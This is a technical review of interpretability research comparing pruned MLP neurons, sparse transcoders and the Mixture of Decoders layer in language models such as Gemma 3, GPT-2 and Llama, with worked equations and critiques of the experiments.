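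The main weakness of the comparison is that the pruned neurons were trained on KL divergence and most of the transcoders were not. Even a short final stage of such training can help an SAE considerably, as noted earlier, so part of the neurons' advantage may come from the training objective. A fairer test would attach the same linear map to each transcoder's output and train it the same way, but Shabalin and Piotrowski don't report one. Their result still shows that a few dozen single-vector units per layer can achieve lower KL divergence than widely used transcoders.

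### Transcoder features that copy neurons

If neurons carry most of what the model needs, we might expect a good transcoder to rediscover them. An earlier post, *Sparse MLP Distillation*, describes training a wider, sparser MLP to imitate the one in a small transformer. Some of the new network's neurons became "neuron simulators" that mimicked the original neurons' activations.

Shabalin and Piotrowski looked for such copies in 13 public transcoders. They call a feature a neuron feature if its encoder and decoder vectors both have a high cosine similarity with the corresponding vectors of one neuron. The cutoff is 0.6 or 0.7, depending on the analysis. These matches are not accidental, because a random vector of the width used in Gemma 3 4B would have a similarity of only about 0.09 with the closest of 20,480 directions.

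The next table gives the share of feature activations that come from neuron features. The Gemma figures are for the Gemma Scope 2 transcoders with small L0.

| Model | Two thirds of the way through (cutoff 0.6) | First half of layers (cutoff 0.7) | Second half of layers (cutoff 0.7) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 1B | 58% | 27% | 48% |
| Gemma 3 4B | 64% | 22% | 53% |
| Gemma 3 12B | 74% | 12% | 43% |
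| Gemma 3 27B | 83% | 22% | 55% |
| Qwen 3 1.7B | 47% | 26% | 14% |
| Qwen 3 4B | 56% | 39% | 51% |
| Qwen 3 8B | 57% | 42% | 52% |
| Qwen 3 14B | 58% | 46% | 55% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 65% | 24% | 34% |

The paper's headline figure, that neuron features account for over half of activations in late layers, depends on the cutoff and the layers chosen. With the stricter cutoff and an average over the second half of the model, their share of activations exceeds half in seven of the 13 transcoders. This share is also far larger than their share of the dictionary, because they fire more than ten times as often as other features. In Gemma 3 4B, they make up only 9% of the dictionary at the layer in the first column.

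Neuron features are usually narrower than the neurons they copy. In layer 22 of Gemma 3 4B, a typical neuron feature fires about a third as often as its neuron is in the top 32.

#### Recurrence across training runs

A feature that describes the model should reappear when researchers retrain the transcoder from a different random start. Shabalin and Piotrowski trained pairs of TopK transcoders on layer 22 of Gemma 3 4B, with 64 active features, and counted the features in one run that had a close match in the other. With 32,000 features, about 9,800 recurred, 78% of them neuron features. With a million, about 22,000 recurred (roughly 2% of the dictionary), 48% of them neuron features. Most of the additional features therefore differed between runs.

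In JumpReLU transcoders with 262,000 features, by contrast, about 67,000 features recurred, although only about 13,000 were neuron features. At least four fifths of the recurring features were therefore not neuron features, and Shabalin and Piotrowski don't explain them. Their abstract's claim that only neuron features correspond stably to something in the MLP is too strong for JumpReLU transcoders, the type used in Gemma Scope 2.

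#### Agreement with the Jacobian

Shabalin and Piotrowski also checked whether transcoders respond to small input changes as the MLP does. Following Lindsey and colleagues, they flattened the Jacobians of the transcoder and the MLP into vectors and measured the cosine similarity between them. In layer 22 of Gemma 3 4B, a Gemma Scope 2 transcoder scored about 0.3. Its neuron features alone scored the same, while its other features alone scored about 0.05.

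A score of 0.3 is low, because even after the best possible rescaling, the transcoder's Jacobian would leave 1 − 0.3², or 91%, of the squared size of the MLP's Jacobian unexplained. In the late layers of the Gemma 3 models, pruned neurons without any trained map scored 0.1 to 0.2 higher than the transcoders. This comparison avoids the problem of unequal training, but it favours neurons in another way, because the MLP's Jacobian is a sum with one term for each neuron and pruning keeps some of those exact terms.

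With K active vectors, the Jacobian has rank at most K, so Shabalin and Piotrowski also calculated the highest score that any matrix of that rank could reach. Pruned neurons achieved most of that score. Since the pruned neurons' scores are well below 1, the maximum is probably well below 1 too, and a unit of higher rank could in principle exceed it.

#### Addition in Llama 3.1 8B

Lindsey and colleagues worried that transcoders break addition into many narrow cases. Feucht and colleagues had traced addition in Llama 3.1 8B to 28 neurons in layer 18, whose activations vary periodically with the numbers being added. In three transcoders for this layer, Shabalin and Piotrowski found between 48 and 87 features that write to the same small output subspace. Most resemble the 28 neurons, so in this layer the transcoders largely kept the model's own units.

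Removing the 28 neurons reduced accuracy on addition from 94.3% to 23.6%. Removing all 87 features in one of the transcoders reduced it to 30.6%. But removing only the 63 closest copies left it at 75.2%, and removing the other 24 had no noticeable effect. These weaker features seem to matter mainly when the copies are absent, so they may not be mere artifacts of training, as Shabalin and Piotrowski suggest.

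### What transcoders find that neurons miss

Transcoders' clearest advantage is in detecting specific phrases. For each of 1,500 common word pairs, such as "social security", Shabalin and Piotrowski chose the single unit in the first six layers that best detected the pair, then looked at the passage that activated this unit most strongly. On Gemma 3 4B, the passage contained the pair in 75.6% of cases for transcoder features and in 0.0% for neurons.

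The advantage was smaller on Qwen 3 4B, at 21.7% against 0.6%. That transcoder had a Matryoshka objective, which also trains smaller portions of the dictionary to reconstruct the output on their own. An ordinary TopK transcoder reached only 2.6%, so the result depends heavily on how the transcoder is trained.

The neurons do contain information about the word pairs, but it is spread across several of them. On Gemma 3 4B, a classifier using eight neurons from one layer ranked a passage with the pair above one without it at least 98% of the time. A classifier using a single neuron did so 85% to 89% of the time, even though that neuron's strongest activations were on other text. A neuron can therefore help to classify a concept without representing it, which is a reason for caution about another of the paper's results. On 113 general classification tasks, neurons beat learned features on average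 in all nine comparisons, for example by 0.877 to 0.849 on Gemma 3 4B (0.5 is chance).

Neurons are also polysemantic outside their strongest activations. In one test, a language model saw ten passages for each of two units and had to decide which unit a new passage belonged to. When the passages came only from the strongest activations, it did about as well for neurons as for transcoder features. When they came from the full range, its accuracy fell noticeably more for neurons. The large activations that remain after pruning are therefore the easiest to interpret, but an explanation based on them omits what the neurons do the rest of the time.

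For example, Gemma 3 4B has no single neuron for "red" in layer 22. When it translates the Russian word for "red", it activates a neuron that responds to "red" and "transparent", another that responds to colours in general, and a third that responds to similar-sounding word pieces such as "ted". A TopK transcoder has features that fire specifically on "red". Shabalin and Piotrowski approximated the decoder vector of one of these features with a weighted sum of four neurons' output vectors, with a cosine similarity of 0.85. In this case, the transcoder seems to have separated meanings that the neurons mix.

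Early layers probably contain more of this mixing. Neuron features made up at most a third of the features in circuits from the first third of each model, but about 40% or more in circuits from the last third for nearly every transcoder. Neurons also explained less of these circuits than the Gemma Scope 2 transcoders did, with a lower replacement score when 10 to 100 units were active per token. Their replacement score was no worse than that of the TopK transcoders.

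### Implications for larger units

Shabalin and Piotrowski tested whether a network with low reconstruction error has also found the model's own units. They trained gated MLPs of different sizes to imitate the MLP in layer 17 of Gemma 3 4B. An MLP with the original 10,240 neurons reached an FVU of 0.023 and closely matched 72.6% of the original neurons. With 1,280 neurons, the FVU was 0.152, similar to that of the transcoders in layer 22, but only 0.9% of the original neurons had a close match, or about 92 out of a possible 1,280. Although these MLPs are dense, they show that a network can reconstruct a layer about as well as a transcoder does while sharing almost none of the layer's units.

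A lower reconstruction error alone therefore doesn't show that one decomposition is more faithful than another. A mixture of experts could reconstruct an MLP's output better than a transcoder does by capturing variation that the later layers don't use. The effect of each replacement on the model's predictions is better evidence, provided that both are trained in the same way.

Shabalin and Piotrowski don't test any layer-level method, and they cite the work on MOLTs only for its Jacobian measure. Their closest experiment uses a version of the pruned neurons in which each active neuron also contributes a rank-one linear map. Such a map can still write in only one direction, and it lowered the FVU slightly or not at all compared with the skip connection alone. Their results weaken the claim that single-vector units must hurt performance, but they don't show whether full matrices would do better.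 Pruned neurons with a trained map would be a useful baseline for testing that, because they need far less training than a transcoder and had a lower KL divergence.

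## How a Mixture of Decoders works

An MLP turns its input into hidden units and multiplies them by a decoder matrix to get its output. A transcoder makes the hidden units sparse, whereas the Mixture of Decoders (MxD) of Oldfield and colleagues leaves them dense and builds a decoder for each token by combining a few from a very large collection.

### From the input to the output

The layer computes its output in three steps.

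1. An encoder matrix E turns the input x into hidden units, z = φ(Eᵀx). Any number of them can be nonzero. The layer has as many hidden units as the original MLP (3,072 in GPT-2) and uses the same nonlinear function φ.
2. A second matrix G, the gate, gives each of the N experts a score. TopK selection then gives a = TopK(Gᵀx), a list of N coefficients with at most K nonzero entries.
3. Each active expert applies its own matrix Wₙ to the hidden units, and the layer adds up the results, weighted by the coefficients:

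MxD(x) = a₁W₁ᵀz + a₂W₂ᵀz + … + a_N W_Nᵀz

The experts are linear in z but not in x, because both z and the coefficients depend on x in a nonlinear way.

Each vector Wₙᵀz changes direction as the hidden units vary, unlike the fixed vector of a transcoder feature.

### Building every expert from one decoder

A full decoder for GPT-2 has 3,072 × 768 entries, or about 2.4 million. Separate decoders for 21,490 experts would need about 51 billion parameters, roughly 400 times as many as the whole of GPT-2. Oldfield and colleagues avoid this by giving all the experts the same decoder D and letting each one rescale it:

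Wₙ = D diag(cₙ)

Here cₙ is a list of 768 numbers, one for each entry of the output, and diag(cₙ) is the matrix with these numbers on its diagonal and zeros elsewhere. Each column of D produces one entry of the output, and multiplying D by diag(cₙ) scales each column by the corresponding number in cₙ. So an expert's output is D's output with each entry multiplied by that number.

For example, take a layer with two hidden units, two output entries and two experts. Let D have the rows (1, 2) and (3, 1), and let the scale factors be c₁ = (1, 1) and c₂ = (2, −1). The first expert's matrix is then D itself, and the second expert's has the rows (2, −2) and (6, −1). With hidden units z = (1, 1) and coefficients a = (1, 0.5), the experts give

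W₁ᵀz = (1 + 3, 2 + 1) = (4, 3)

W₂ᵀz = (2 + 6, −2 − 1) = (8, −3)

and the layer's output is (4, 3) + 0.5 × (8, −3) = (8, 1.5).

There is a much faster way to get the same answer. Since Wₙᵀz = cₙ * (Dᵀz), where * multiplies two lists entry by entry, every term in the sum contains the same vector Dᵀz. Taking it outside the sum gives

MxD(x) = (a₁c₁ + a₂c₂ + … + a_N c_N) * (Dᵀz) = (Cᵀa) * (Dᵀz)

where the rows of C are the lists c₁, c₂ and so on. In the example, Cᵀa is (1, 1) + 0.5 × (2, −1) = (2, 0.5), and Dᵀz is (4, 3). Their product is again (8, 1.5).

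We call Dᵀz the base output and Cᵀa the combined scale. An ordinary dense MLP produces the base output, and the experts affect the layer's output only through the combined scale.

With 32 active experts in GPT-2, applying their matrices one at a time would take about 75 million multiplications per token, while the fast form takes about 2.4 million. The gate still has to score all 21,490 experts to choose the 32, which takes another 16.5 million. Including the encoder, an MxD layer needs about 21.2 million multiplications per token, compared with 18.9 million for a transcoder of the same size and 4.7 million for the original MLP. Oldfield and colleagues hope that sparse layers can replace the original MLPs in working models, and they list the amount of computation the gate needs as a limitation.

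### The rank of an expert

The rank of a matrix is the number of independent directions in which it can write. Oldfield and colleagues prove that

rank(Wₙ) = rank(D)

whenever no entry of cₙ is zero. The proof is short. Multiplying D by another matrix can't raise its rank, so rank(Wₙ) is at most rank(D). If cₙ has no zeros, diag(cₙ) has an inverse, so D = Wₙ diag(cₙ)⁻¹. By the same rule, rank(D) is at most rank(Wₙ), and the two must be equal.

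In the example, D and both experts have rank 2. If c₂ were (2, 0), the second expert's matrix would have the rows (2, 0) and (6, 0), so it could write only along the first axis. In GPT-2, D can have rank up to 768, the full output width, and every expert without a zero scale factor has the same rank as D. The measured ranks in the trained layers were close to this maximum.

Full rank is little evidence of what an expert has learned. An expert with random scale factors would have full rank too, because almost certainly none of the 768 factors would be exactly zero. Rank also doesn't depend on the size of the nonzero scale factors, so an expert with 700 scale factors of 0.001 and 68 of 1 has full rank, even though 700 of its 768 output entries are close to zero.

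The comparison with the low-rank experts from the earlier rank experiment is more informative. Those experts have matrices of the form

Wₙ = A diag(cₙ) Bᵀ

where A has R columns and B has R columns, so the rescaling happens in a space of R dimensions and no expert can have a rank above R. An MxD has the same form with R equal to the output width and B equal to the identity matrix. It therefore removes the bottleneck and also saves the parameters of B. The price is that the experts have to rescale the output entries themselves, rather than R directions chosen during training.

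### Counting the parameters

For a fair comparison, Oldfield and colleagues choose the number of experts so that an MxD has about as many parameters as a transcoder. The parameter counts for GPT-2, excluding bias terms, are as follows.

| Part | MxD | Transcoder |
|---|---|---|
| Encoder | 768 × 3,072 = 2,359,296 | 768 × 24,576 = 18,874,368 |
| Decoder | 3,072 × 768 = 2,359,296 | 24,576 × 768 = 18,874,368 |
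| Gate | 768 × 21,490 = 16,504,320 | – |
| Scale factors | 21,490 × 768 = 16,504,320 | – |
| Total | 37,727,232 | 37,748,736 |

The MxD and the transcoder each have about 37.7 million parameters. An expert uses 768 gate weights and 768 scale factors, as many parameters as a transcoder feature uses for its encoder and decoder vectors. Because the MxD also has a dense encoder and decoder, it has about 3,000 fewer sparse units than the transcoder. These two dense matrices have as many weights as the original MLP and make up an eighth of the new layer's parameters.

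Rescaling the hidden units instead of the output would give Wₙ = diag(cₙ)D, the form used by MoV, an earlier method for adapting language models to instructions. But GPT-2 has four times as many hidden units as output entries, so each cₙ would be four times as long. Oldfield and colleagues estimate that MxD fits about four times as many experts into the same number of parameters. That ratio holds for the scale factors alone. If we also count each expert's 768 numbers in the gate, an MoV expert has 3,840 parameters and an MxD expert has 1,536, so MxD fits 2.5 times as many experts.

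Rescaling the hidden units could make an expert easier to interpret, because it could set most of its scale factors to zero and keep only the few hidden units that matter on its tokens. An MxD expert can't do this, because its scale factors apply only after D has mixed all the hidden units.

### The version for gated MLPs

A gated MLP computes its hidden units as

z = ψ(E_gateᵀx) * (Eᵀx)

where ψ is a nonlinear function. An MxD for such a layer computes z in this way and leaves everything else unchanged, because neither the rank result nor the fast form depends on where z comes from. Oldfield and colleagues use this version for Llama 3.2 3B. Each hidden unit now needs three vectors instead of two, but Llama's MLP has fewer hidden units relative to its width than GPT-2's, so the dense part again makes up about an eighth of the layer. The layer has 86,015 experts and about 604 million parameters,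 the same total as a transcoder with 98,304 features.

Oldfield and colleagues point out that a gated MLP already resembles a mixture of experts. The entries of ψ(E_gateᵀx) act as coefficients. Each coefficient multiplies one entry of Eᵀx, which is the same as scaling the output of an expert whose weight matrix is E with all but one column set to zero. The hidden units of a gated MLP are therefore a mixture of rank-one experts, most of them active on every token. This mixture would take the MxD form if the coefficients were sparse and a learned matrix let each coefficient rescale every entry instead of just one.

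### The shared expert

Training starts as it does for a skip transcoder, with D at zero and the output equal to the MLP's average output.

One expert then tends to become a shared expert, which applies a common base transformation and leaves the other K − 1 active experts to handle what is particular to each token. Nothing in the layer's design singles this expert out in advance. Some mixture-of-experts large language models include shared experts by design, and Oldfield and colleagues cite the DeepSeekMoE project's argument that this helps the remaining experts specialise.

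Training starts with D at zero, which may encourage a shared expert, though this is a guess. While D is zero, small changes to the scale factors or the gate don't affect the output, so D has to change first. The direction in which a token updates a column of D depends on the sign of the combined scale for that entry. If different experts give different signs on different tokens, the updates partly cancel. An expert that is active everywhere gives the same sign everywhere, so D can train quickly.

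Oldfield and colleagues compare the shared expert to the skip connection in a skip transcoder, since both handle the part of the computation that tokens have in common. But the skip connection is a linear map with about 590,000 parameters in GPT-2, and the shared expert passes on the output of a nonlinear MLP with eight times as many parameters. The shared expert also takes up one of the K places, which the skip connection does not.

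Oldfield and colleagues train MxDs without a shared expert by randomising K during training, and report that this slightly reduces performance. Removing the shared expert changes what the remaining experts contribute, but the dense MLP underneath can remain just as important. In the worked example, the first expert could be the shared one, with a coefficient of 1 on every token. If we remove it and add its contribution to the second expert, whose scale factors become c₂ + 2c₁ = (4, 1), the combined scale is still 0.5 × (4, 1) = (2, 0.5) and the output is still (8, 1.5). In a layer with 32 active experts, each could carry a small part of the common transformation in the same way.

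### What belongs to a single expert

In the talk *Beyond Neuron-Level Sparsity*, Chrysos (2026), one of MxD's developers, describes the method as expanding a dense layer into thousands of specialised, full-rank sublayers. This is correct, but in the equations the specialisation and the rank have different sources. In GPT-2, each expert's matrix has 2,359,296 entries, and only 768 scale factors are specific to that expert. The rank comes from D, which all the experts share.

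Oldfield and colleagues attribute specialisation to each expert learning only from the tokens the gate sends it. With the shared decoder, only the expert's scale factors and its part of the gate learn this way, while D and the encoder learn from every token.

The fast form also reveals something unexpected about the sparse half of the layer. The combined scale is

Cᵀa = a₁c₁ + a₂c₂ + … + a_N c_N, with a = TopK(Gᵀx)

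which is exactly the formula for a transcoder. A transcoder uses the resulting sum as its output, while an MxD uses it to multiply the output of a dense MLP. Whether we should call this layer-level sparsity is partly a matter of description. Before the multiplication, the experts are neuron-level units in the sense defined earlier.

The shared decoder imposes two further limits. First, an expert can't change the relative weights of the hidden units for any output entry. In the example, the first column of D is (1, 3), so the second hidden unit has three times the weight of the first in the first output entry. The corresponding column of W₂ is (2, 6), which has the same ratio. Every other expert has this ratio too, unless its scale factor for that entry is zero.

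Second, the experts can't differ from one another by a rotation. In the addition example, a digit is a point on a circle, and adding another digit rotates it. Suppose one expert handles adding 0 and leaves the digit's two coordinates unchanged. Its matrix D diag(c) is then the identity, so D must be diagonal, and so must the matrix of every other expert. But adding 1 is a rotation by 36°, whose matrix has nonzero entries off the diagonal. Ten MxD experts acting on those coordinates therefore can't implement the ten rotations, though ten separate linear maps could. The layer as a whole might still learn to add, because the dense encoder receives both numbers and can compute the sum before the experts act. The explanation of addition would then lie in the hidden units rather than the experts.

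The Jacobian has the same division into a dense part and a sparse part. While the set of active experts stays the same, it is

J = diag(Cᵀa) J_base + diag(Dᵀz) Σ cₙgₙᵀ, summed over the active experts

where J_base is the Jacobian of the base output and gₙ is the expert's column of the gate. The second term has a rank of at most K, like the Jacobian of a transcoder. The first term can have full rank, and unlike the fixed matrix in a skip transcoder, it changes from token to token. An MxD can therefore respond to small changes in every direction of its input, but it owes this ability to the dense MLP.

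Writing out both sums gives another view of how much the layer uses on each token:

MxD(x) = Σ aₙz_h (cₙ * d_h), summed over all experts n and hidden units h

where d_h is row h of D. The layer effectively has about 66 million vectors cₙ * d_h, one for each pair of an expert and a hidden unit, built from fewer than 25,000 stored ones. With 32 active experts and 3,072 nonzero hidden units, the sum has 98,304 terms on a single token. A transcoder with K = 32 has 32. How much this matters for understanding the layer depends on whether the hidden units need an explanation of their own, which a later section takes up.

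### How closely the layer can copy the original MLP

Because the dense part has the same width and nonlinear function as the original MLP, it can be an exact copy of it. Let E = E∗ and D = D∗, so that the base output equals the original output. If the combined scale is 1 for every entry on every token, then

MxD(x) = (1, 1, …, 1) * MLP(x) = MLP(x)

and the splice cost is zero, whatever the value of K. The experts in this solution do nothing useful. A TopK transcoder has no such solution, even though 24,576 features are more than enough to copy all 3,072 neurons, because only K of the copies could be active at once.

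The combined scale only has to be close to 1. If each of its entries is within ε of 1, the squared error is at most ε² times the squared length of the original output, so scale factors that are off by 10% give a squared error of at most 1%. By comparison, the ordinary TopK transcoder with 32 features that Shabalin and Piotrowski trained on Gemma 3 4B left about 20% of the variance unexplained. The two measures divide by slightly different quantities, but an MxD with a copied MLP would do as badly only if its scale factors were off by about 44%.

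Let D∗ be the decoder from the worked example, so that the original output is (4, 3). Suppose a shared expert has scale factors (1, 1) and a coefficient of 1, and a specialised expert has scale factors (0.1, −0.1) and a coefficient of 0.5. The combined scale is (1.05, 0.95) and the output is (4.2, 2.85), so the squared error is 0.25% of the original output's squared length. The layer is very accurate and the specialised expert could respond to a clear concept, but the accuracy comes from the shared expert.

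#### What the gate has to do

This argument requires the gate to keep the combined scale Cᵀa nearly constant from token to token, with no entry close to zero. The entries need not be 1. If the combined scale is always (2, 0.5), for example, dividing the first column of D by 2 and the second by 0.5 gives the same result as a combined scale of (1, 1).

The simplest way to achieve this is with a shared expert that is among the K highest-scoring experts on every token and has a nearly constant coefficient. A gate with a bias term can easily provide such a coefficient. Without a bias term, the gate would need to use a direction in which its inputs hardly vary. The other active experts must also have small coefficients or small scale factors, or their contributions must roughly cancel.

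The layer could also give all the experts nearly identical scale factors, but an accurate copy would then require the sum of the active coefficients to stay constant. TopK doesn't guarantee this, because it leaves the selected scores unchanged. If the sum varied between 0.8 and 1.2, the error could reach 4% on some tokens. A gate that divided the selected coefficients by their sum would remove this source of error, and the copy would be exact if the experts were identical.

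#### Whether training finds such a solution

The equations show only that this solution exists. Oldfield and colleagues don't start from the original weights, so the dense part has to learn its function by imitation. This seems feasible, since Shabalin and Piotrowski's dense MLP of the original width learned to imitate a layer of Gemma 3 4B very closely.

Some of Oldfield and colleagues' results also fit this account. If the dense part reproduces most of the original layer's output, the loss should depend little on the number of active experts, and they found similar performance at every sparsity they tried. The nonlinear function should also matter, since hidden units of a different kind can't copy the original ones exactly. In their ablations, layers with GELU or gated hidden units were much more accurate than layers with ReLU.

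Oldfield and colleagues report that the experts in their trained layers are diverse and don't collapse to the base decoder, which rules out all the experts being identical. A shared expert could still provide most of the output while many diverse experts make small corrections, because only the combined scale has to stay constant, and each expert's scale factors can vary.

A direct test would be to replace the combined scale with its average over many tokens and splice the layer into the model again. If the loss hardly changed, the dense part would account for most of the layer's fidelity. A sharp rise would mean that the trained layer depends on its experts, even though a layer of the same form could work without them. Training the dense part alone for the same number of tokens would show how much the experts add when the dense part can adapt to their absence.

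## What the tests of Mixture of Decoders found

Oldfield and colleagues report neither of these tests, but they trained a large set of MxDs and transcoders under the same conditions. The MxDs imitated the original layers much more accurately. The results show less clearly how much of this accuracy comes from the experts.

### Models, layers and training

The main experiments used GPT-2, Pythia-410M, Pythia-1.4B and Llama 3.2 3B. In each model, the researchers trained transcoders, skip transcoders and MxDs to imitate one MLP layer, varying the number of active units. They then did the same for a second layer.

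The 108 trained layers include the baselines. The main run has 60 layers, which works out to five values of K for each of the three methods in each of the four models. The other 48 come from training on a second layer in each model, with four values of K. So 36 of the 108 are MxDs, which imitate eight different MLPs.

| Model | Transcoder features | MxD experts | Parameters (transcoder and MxD) | Parameters (skip transcoder) |
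|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 24,576 | 21,490 | 37.7 million | 38.4 million |
| Pythia-410M | 32,768 | about 28,700 | 67.1 million | 68.2 million |
| Pythia-1.4B | 65,536 | about 57,300 | 268.5 million | 272.7 million |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 98,304 | 86,015 | 604 million | about 613 million |

Every network trained on 480 million tokens of OpenWebText, a public collection of web pages, in passages of 128 tokens. All used the same learning rate and TopK selection. TopK rules out shrinkage as a reason for the transcoders' higher error. In a separate test, both MxDs and transcoders did better with TopK than with L1.

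The training objective for a replacement layer f is

E [ ‖MLP(x) − f(x)‖² / ‖MLP(x)‖ ]

where E is an average over tokens. Oldfield and colleagues call this the normalised reconstruction loss. As printed, it divides by the length of the output and not by its square, so its value depends on the scale of the layer's outputs. The values therefore aren't comparable with the FVU figures from other studies, or between models, but the ratio between two methods on the same layer is still meaningful.

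### Cross-entropy and reconstruction error

In the main run, splicing in an MxD gave a lower cross-entropy than splicing in a transcoder or skip transcoder, for all four models and every value of K. On the second layers, Oldfield and colleagues claim a clear advantage only at small K. They plot the losses without listing them, so there is no reported loss increase in nats to compare with other studies.

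However, the possible improvement is limited. Paulo and colleagues found that a skip transcoder with 32 active features raised the cross-entropy of Pythia-410M by 0.43%. A perfect imitation of the same layer would remove only that increase, which is about 0.013 nats if the model starts at 3 nats. The skip transcoders in the MxD study were trained on 480 million tokens instead of 8 billion, so they may have raised cross-entropy more and left more room for improvement.

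The difference in reconstruction error was much larger. At the smallest values of K, the MxDs' error was as low as a tenth of the transcoders'. At that ratio, if a transcoder left 20% of a layer's output unexplained, an MxD would leave 2%.

A later version of the paper adds a test on Gemma 2 27B, a much larger model. The researchers trained one network of each kind on layer 20 with K = 32. To fit training into memory, they used half as many features relative to the model's width and an eighth of the usual batch size, and they stopped after 50,000 steps.

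| Replacement | Error at 10,000 steps | Error at 30,000 steps | Error at 50,000 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transcoder | 0.147 | 0.128 | 0.119 |
| Skip transcoder | 0.128 | 0.102 | 0.093 |
| MxD | 0.098 | 0.093 | 0.069 |

The MxD had the lowest error throughout training. At the end, its error was 42% below the transcoder's and 26% below the skip transcoder's, far short of a tenfold reduction. All three errors were still falling, so these figures may not hold for fully trained networks. The MxD's lead over the skip transcoder also fell from 23% to 9% before rising to 26%, which suggests that a single measurement of the gap can be fairly noisy.

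### Matching the original model's text

Oldfield and colleagues also compared the text the models write. They took the first four words of 512 OpenWebText passages, had the original model continue each for 32 tokens, then repeated this with one MLP replaced. They counted how many continuations stayed identical to the original for the first n tokens. For GPT-2 and Pythia-410M, the MxDs matched the original far more often than the other methods did.

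This is a strict test because one changed token usually changes everything after it. If a splice preserved each token with 99% probability, independently of the others, 72% of the 32-token continuations would match, compared with only 19% at 95% probability.

The researchers print about the first dozen words of each continuation for the first eight prompts. The next table shows how many of these openings match the original model's.

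| Replacement | Pythia-410M (of 8) | GPT-2 (of 8) |
|---|---|---|
| MxD | 7 | 4 |
| Transcoder | 3 | 0 |
| Skip transcoder | 1 | 1 |
| Sparse autoencoder | 0 | 0 |

Eight prompts are too few to rank the weaker methods, but they give an idea of the errors. Given the prompt "Democratic Virginia Gov. Terry", GPT-2 continued with "McAuliffe (D)" and a sentence about his not seeking re-election. It produced the same text with an MxD in place, but labelled McAuliffe a Republican with a transcoder or an SAE.

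Some mismatches are harmless, but the test counts them as failures just as it counts a change of party. In Pythia-410M, the MxD's one failure begins with "(DHS)" being added after "Department of Homeland Security".

The MxDs did better on reconstruction error, cross-entropy and generated text, so they can't merely be reproducing variation that the later layers ignore. This agreement strengthens the case for MxD because the measures can conflict. In Shabalin and Piotrowski's experiments, the replacement with the higher reconstruction error often preserved the model's predictions better.

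### How much the encoder explains

An MxD can use whatever nonlinear function the original MLP uses. Oldfield and colleagues tested how much this matters by training MxDs with different encoders and K = 32 on the same number of tokens as in the main experiments.

GPT-2 and the Pythia models use GELU, which multiplies each number by the probability that a standard normal variable falls below it. For large positive inputs, GELU is nearly the same as ReLU. An input of 3 gives 2.996 with GELU and 3 with ReLU. They differ more near zero, where an input of −0.5 gives −0.154 with GELU and 0 with ReLU. In the best case, MxDs with GELU had half the error of MxDs with ReLU.

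A transcoder would gain little from the same change, because TopK keeps only the largest activations, where the two functions are nearly equal. The MxD benefits because it also keeps thousands of small activations.

If the MxD's lead over a transcoder were tenfold in one of these models, GELU would account for a factor of two, leaving a factor of five. The test doesn't show that the experts produce this remaining factor, because an MxD with ReLU still has a dense encoder and decoder, which could also contribute to it.

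In Llama 3.2 3B, which has gated MLPs, an MxD with a matching gated encoder had almost ten times less error than MxDs with an ordinary ReLU or GELU encoder. All of these MxDs have the same TopK selection and the same kind of experts, which can have full rank, so neither the rank of the experts nor the choice of a matrix as the sparse unit can explain the difference.

In every model, the transcoder's reconstruction error was at most about ten times that of the MxD. If an ungated MxD for Llama has almost ten times the error of a gated one, its error should be close to the transcoder's, and perhaps larger. This is only an estimate, because both factors are rough figures from plots and may not come from exactly the same K. But it suggests that, for Llama, most of the improvement in reconstruction error depends on copying the gated form of the original layer.

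Oldfield and colleagues count this flexibility as an advantage of MxD, which is reasonable if the aim is an accurate replacement. It is a poor test of whether matrices are better sparse units than vectors, because the transcoders in the comparison had no gated encoder. A transcoder could have one. Its feature activations would be

z = TopK( ψ(E_gateᵀx) * (Eᵀx) )

and each feature would still write one fixed vector. It would need three vectors per feature instead of two, so a transcoder of the same total size would have two thirds as many features. Shabalin and Piotrowski's pruned neurons have roughly this form, and they had lower KL divergence than transcoders but higher reconstruction error. Gated features might therefore help the model's predictions more than the reconstruction.

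### Why the loss hardly changes with K

An MxD's splice cost, unlike a transcoder's, was similar at every K tested. Oldfield and colleagues regard this as a major advantage because explanations with fewer active units are usually easier to understand.

There are at least three possible reasons for the flat curve:

- Each expert is so capable that a few are enough.
- The splice cost is already close to zero at the smallest K, so additional experts have nothing left to improve.
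- The dense part does most of the work, so the number of experts makes little difference.

The last two can both be true, and the dense part could be the reason so little performance is lost. The encoder results favour this combination, because changing the dense part had a large effect on the error. The low-rank mixtures mentioned earlier also favour it, because they too have a dense encoder and performed far better than transcoders.

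In the layers trained without a shared expert, the number of active experts, K, varied randomly between 16 and 48 during training. On GPT-2 and Pythia-410M, the reconstruction error was comparable with that of ordinary training. This adds some evidence that the layers do not depend heavily on having exactly the right set of experts, because varying K would probably have increased the error more if they did.

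Nearly all the experts fired at least once over about a million tokens. A small group fired on around 1% of tokens, compared with an average of 0.15% for GPT-2 at K = 32. But an expert can fire regularly and still make only a small correction to the output.

Testing lower values of K would help to separate these explanations. In the ordinary GPT-2 and Pythia-410M layers, the same expert scored highest for every token in the researchers' test prompt. With K = 1, such a layer would use this expert for almost every token, so it would amount to a dense MLP with nearly fixed scale factors on its output. If performance barely fell, the other 21,489 experts in the GPT-2 layer would contribute little to its accuracy, though they might still help with interpretability.

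### Fairness of the comparison

Oldfield and colleagues give MxDs and transcoders the same total number of parameters, but not the same number that affect the output on a given token. Once the gate or encoder has chosen the active units, the output of a GPT-2 transcoder with K = 32 depends on 32 × (768 + 768) = 49,152 weights. An MxD uses the same number of weights for its active experts, plus another 4.7 million in its dense part.

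| GPT-2 layer, K = 32 | Total parameters | Weights used after selection |
|---|---|---|
| Transcoder | 37.7 million | 0.05 million |
| Skip transcoder | 38.4 million | 0.64 million |
| MxD | 37.7 million | 4.77 million |
| Original MLP | 4.7 million | 4.7 million |

By this count, the MxD uses 97 times as many weights as the transcoder and slightly more than the original layer, so it should be expected to imitate that layer more closely than the transcoder does. Whether the comparison at equal K is fair depends on whether the dense part needs explaining.

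Besides the missing control with the dense part alone, a second control would be even more useful for judging the sparse unit. It would add transcoder features to a dense MLP instead of using experts to rescale its output:

ŷ = Dᵀφ(Eᵀx) + z₁d₁ + z₂d₂ + …

With 21,490 features, this network would have the same dense part and the same number of parameters as the GPT-2 MxD, but each sparse unit would write a single vector. If it did as well as the MxD, the dense part would explain the MxD's advantage over transcoders. If it did clearly worse, that would be good evidence that the experts contribute to the advantage.

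The training budget may also favour the MxD. At K = 32, an average transcoder feature is active on about 625,000 of the 480 million training tokens in GPT-2 and about 156,000 in Llama. The MxD's experts are each trained on similarly few tokens, but its dense part learns from all of them. Transcoders might therefore catch up somewhat with longer training. Using the same learning rate for every network may also have skewed the results, since a rate that suits one design may not suit another.

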